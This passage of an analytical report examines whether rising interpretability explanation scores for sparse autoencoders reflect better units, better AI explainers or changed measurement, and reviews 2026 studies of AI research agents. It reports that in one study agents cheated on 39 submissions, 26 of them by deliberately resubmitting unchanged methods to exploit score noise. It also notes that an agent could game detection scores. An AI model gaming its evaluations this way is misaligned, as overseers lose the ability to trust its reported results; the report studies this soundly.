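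For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions. The researchers used five to choose how strongly to amplify the latent and five to test it. A judge model rated the presence of the concept (C), whether the answer followed the instruction (I) and its fluency (F), each from 0 to 2. The steering score was the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

It is close to zero if any of the ratings is, so mentioning the concept in nonsense earns nothing.

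Wang and colleagues ranked SAEs by interpretability and by how well they steered, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs placed in the same order minus the share placed in opposite orders. Overall, τ was 0.298 (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). This means the more interpretable SAE in a pair steered better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A high interpretability score is therefore only weak evidence that an SAE is useful.

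The relation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs.

| Latents active per token | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| About 50 | 0.54 |
| About 80 | 0.35 |
| About 160 | 0.18 |
| About 320 | 0.18 |
| About 520 | −0.22 |
| About 820 | −0.05 |

Here, scores became more informative as SAEs got sparser, whereas one might expect them to become less informative if sparsity merely made latents easier to grade. But each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the first row's value is clearly different from zero. The 15 SAEs also come from three language models, so differences between the models may have contributed to the result.

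Some latents have little effect when amplified, so Wang and colleagues selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by about 53 per cent over the best earlier selection method, and the relation with interpretability disappeared. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the latents that steer best. According to the paper's outline, however, this second analysis compared interpretability with the *gain* in steering from selection, so interpretable SAEs might gain no more than others and still steer better overall.

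Paulo and colleagues got a more favourable result for the latents in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. They compared latents from a trained SAE with latents from their random SAE using intervention scoring, which uses the text a model writes when a latent is amplified. The trained SAE's latents had effects that were easier to describe, especially when the intervention was strong, and they scored higher with their own descriptions than with shuffled ones. The test doesn't involve rejecting random inactive passages, so latents gain no grading advantage from activating rarely.

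Neither study of effects included neurons. Bricken and colleagues' output test did, and latents scored higher than neurons on it. Easy negatives contributed nothing to that lead, but the result comes from a single one-layer model.

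## What each answer would say about AI research ability

In describing its 2023 study of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that "we want to automate the alignment research work itself", meaning research into making AI systems do what people intend. It also expected the explanations to improve as models did. If so, a rising explanation score measures AI getting better at research, and one could extend the trend to estimate when models will do such work without people. Whether that is reasonable depends on what raised the score.

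### What each cause would imply

If better units raised the scores, people made the problem easier for the models. When the same model describes both neurons and latents, the gap between the scores can't be evidence that models have improved. To find the better units, researchers had to notice that neurons mix topics, suspect superposition, and devise a loss that favours sparse reconstruction. Anyone who extrapolates the score credits AI with that research and assumes that people will keep finding units that are easier to explain.

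If better units account for a share u of the gain, attributing the whole gain to the explainers overstates their contribution by a factor of 1/(1 − u). For the fuzzing scores on Gemma, u is roughly 66 to 79 per cent, so the factor is about 3 to 5.

A score that rose because of the units is weak evidence about whether the models improved. People chose the architecture and the loss, and an optimiser found the latents' 131,000 directions. But an optimiser also fits an ordinary regression, and few people would call that AI doing research.

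If better explainers raised the scores, AI did improve, but at a narrow skill. In the standard procedure, the explainer only summarises what the passages it receives have in common. Someone studying a network also has to decide which components are worth explaining, which experiment would distinguish between two hypotheses, and when to abandon a hypothesis. A model could write perfect summaries without being able to do any of this.

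Explainers that run experiments do more of a researcher's work, and experimenting raised GPT-5's scores on latents. Experimenting made little difference in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent studied circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task. For each component, it proposed hypotheses and chose experiments over several rounds, making about 14 tool calls on average. A one-shot version answered in a single pass from a fixed set of experimental results. On six circuits that people had already analysed, the two versions matched the published explanations about equally well.

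The test may not have been able to show an advantage. Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one published analysis, and it could guess others from superficial cues. Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary passages and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42 per cent of the time. So matching a published answer, like scoring well on an easy detection test, is weak evidence that a system could have done the original research.

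If scores rose because the measurement changed, the trend supports neither inference. Scorers are a partial exception because they are models too. When a stronger scorer raises the score of an unchanged description, AI has improved at applying descriptions, but this is even less like research than writing them is.

### The case for counting joint output

A good reply to the argument that better units make the rise a human achievement is that the combined output of people and models is what matters. If the head of a laboratory turns a question into a test and delegates it to technicians who can run it a thousand times a day, the laboratory gets more science done, and nobody discounts the results because the test is easy to run. An SAE is useful in the same way, because it divides a network into many small questions that a model can answer.

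The fall in cost supports this reply. EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could explain 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 with Llama 3.1, and that earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Choi and colleagues' annotator needed 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, explaining the same number of latents by hand would take 90,000 hours, or about 45 working years.

Much of the saving came from dividing the work better. Scoring a million latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by detection or fuzzing. Writing the descriptions added $3,400 per million. For 1.5 million latents, the total comes to about $149,000 with simulation and $8,900 with detection or fuzzing, so changing the test made the job about 17 times cheaper with the same model. Switching from Claude to Llama made it another 6.5 times cheaper, according to EleutherAI's totals.

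The same prices imply that the $1,300 pays for one description per latent and a test of that description on only about five passages. Testing each description on 200 passages with Claude would cost nearly $160,000, so the price is low partly because it includes so little testing.

Delegation also requires someone who can tell good work from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI system sabotages it. Many of its tasks are hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that was not aligned. Explanation scoring has a small version of this problem, because a description as imprecise as "stop" for "don't stop" can get a nearly perfect detection score.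 A pipeline could easily write a million such descriptions, and their scores would not reveal the imprecision.

Cheap descriptions also speed up only part of the work. If models do a share f of a project and make that share s times cheaper, the whole project becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Suppose that writing and scoring descriptions made up 90 per cent of the original cost and is now 150 times cheaper. The whole project is then about 9.4 times cheaper, and free descriptions would make it only 10 times cheaper. Joint output therefore reasonably measures how much interpretability research gets done. But to forecast when AI could do the research alone, we need to know whether it can take over the rest of the work, including designing new units.

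### Who designs the units now

Most interpretability agents still use units that people designed. In *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes asking its agent Scribe to find interesting latents in an existing SAE for Evo 2, a model of genomes. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system has a discovery stage that searches an existing set of latents, using statistical tests to find those that separate one group of prompts from others.

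*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents make such selections. The researchers gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text, and an SAE with 131,072 latents for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, the agent wrote its own test passages, compared latents and submitted one. The researchers compared that choice with a latent selected by experts.

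The activation score in this benchmark is 100 × (2A − 1), where A is the probability that a passage expressing the concept activates the latent more than a control passage does. The best agent scored 92.91 (A ≈ 0.965) and the expert latents scored 98.92 (A ≈ 0.995). For steering, a judge rated how much more the concept appeared in the model's text, and the best agent scored 31.47 while the expert latents scored 57.75.

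The comparison may exaggerate the steering gap. The researchers used the expert latents, some of which came from public steering presets, at a preset strength, while they adjusted the agents' interventions to avoid garbled text. However, Tan and colleagues found that agents often misread their own measurements, a problem that would affect other kinds of research too.

Designing a unit is harder to assess because nobody knows the correct set of directions in a real language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from known directions. Its main dataset has about 16,000 directions. The best human-designed SAE reached an F1 of 0.88 at detecting when each direction was present, compared with 0.97 for a supervised logistic regression.

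In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) gave this problem to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude repeatedly proposed an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and reported the result. F1 rose to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional input from Chanin, it reached 0.97.

One of the improvements came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning, which Claude found online. An ordinary SAE computes its latents in one step. Claude adapted the paper's algorithm, LISTA, so that the encoder checks what its first reconstruction missed and corrects the latents. In outline, each correction is

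a ← TopK(a + ηW(x − x̂))

where a is the list of latent activations, x̂ is the current reconstruction, W contains the encoder's weights, and η sets the size of the correction. Chanin had never heard of the algorithm. He had suggested several of the other changes, or included them as options in code that Claude could read, so the final F1 was joint output as well.

In a comment on the post, Bart Bussmann reported that his own Claude agents had reached 0.989 on the same task by a different method. After an SAE has chosen its active latents, the method tests whether each one is needed by calculating

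sᵢ = dᵢ · (x − x̂ + aᵢdᵢ)

The expression in brackets is the part of the input that remains unexplained without latent i. If little of it lies along the latent's direction dᵢ, the method switches the latent off. For example, suppose the input is exactly d₁ and the encoder sets a₁ to 1 and a₂ to 0.3. The first latent explains the whole input, so s₂ is 0 and the method switches the second latent off.

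Neither result shows that AI can design better units for a real language model. Bussmann had not tested his agents' method on one. Chanin's tests were inconclusive because the LISTA encoder seemed to break at a step size of 0.3, and its effect at smaller steps was hard to distinguish from noise. He suspects that Claude fitted its changes too closely to one artificial dataset. With more than three corrections, for example, the SAE reconstructed its input better but tracked the true directions less well. The benchmark's creators had seen another flexible encoder fail in the same way.

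Claude also made mistakes of judgement. It once declared that an idea had failed when a bug had prevented the experiment from testing it, and it tended to keep building on the first thing that worked. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) say in *The Agentic Scientist* that fully autonomous research agents have a similar problem, exploring a narrow range of ideas and pursuing short-term gains in the score.

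AI systems also design other things for models to explain. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent repeatedly rewrites a type of prediction model for tables of data to improve both its accuracy and a language model's ability to answer numerical questions from a printout of the fitted model. Applying this approach to units would be risky if detection or fuzzing scores were the only target, because an agent could raise them by building latents that each respond to a single word. Such latents can score well even in an untrained network.

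These cases of AI-designed units date from 2026, and none shows an improvement in explanation scores on a real language model. The SAEs and transcoders behind the published gains were already in use by then. AI may soon contribute to the gains from better units, but there is little reason to credit it with those measured so far.

### Measuring research directly

Explanation scores are indirect evidence about AI research ability because people do most of the research apart from writing the description. Two studies from the summer of 2026 had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 do more of that work, including choosing the method and designing experiments.

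In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce known problems in language models, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Each team of five agents worked on one problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and saw its score on several benchmarks before trying again. For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

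The study compared these methods with ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems that had one. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the highest of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error with standard deviation s, the highest would still be about 2.6s above the average. Of the 1,601 methods the agents submitted, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those an agent deliberately exploited this noise by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

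Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. At $4 an hour per agent, a full 48-hour run by five agents costs $960, not counting the computing time for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost the study $1,200. The low cost of this search supports the delegation reply better than the price of descriptions does, because the agents also chose what to try.

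Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a ready-made score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent with six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one of the agents' papers a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

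The agents did the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Their first hypotheses were similar to the human authors'. They failed mainly at deciding what to do next. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other had to design a way to detect when new data differ from what a model was built for. After a few signals from inside the model didn't work, the agent concluded that no such signal would. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

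Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had their own answers to the same questions. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions produced similar failures. The results describe the agents of mid-2026 and may soon be out of date, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

Both studies give more direct evidence about research ability than explanation scores do. The agents had to choose an approach, gather their own evidence and decide how to respond to it. The researchers judged whether the result solved the problem or answered the question, and compared it with what experienced people had proposed or produced.

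These results still leave the problem of dividing credit. People also built the software that coordinated the agents, and Lange and colleagues found signs in their own system that reliable autonomous research depends on this software as well as on the model. To show progress in the models, a series of such results over time would have to keep the software fixed or measure its effect separately.

The difference between the two studies' results also resembles the unit effect. The same model succeeded when people gave it a measurable target and failed when it had to judge for itself what would count as an answer. The studies also used different coordinating software and standards of success, so the target may not explain the whole difference. But an agent's success on a well-specified problem, like an explainer's success on sparse latents, partly reflects how well people prepared the task.

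Designing units for real language models falls between the two kinds of task. There are benchmarks to optimise, but *SynthSAEBench* reports that those based on language models are too noisy to tell one improved SAE design from another. Chanin also estimates that properly testing a single change on them can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing. The Anthropic agents' best method was chosen from about 150, and testing that many changes at this price would cost at least $150,000. On the artificial data, 150 training runs take about 50 hours on one GPU.

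A direct test of unit design would give agents and researchers the same budget to train sparse networks on one language model. Both groups would then apply their designs, unchanged, to a second model. The same explainer would describe all the latents, and the same scorer would judge the descriptions on passages that include near misses. The test should also measure how well each design preserves the model's predictions, as the comparison of transcoders with SAEs did.
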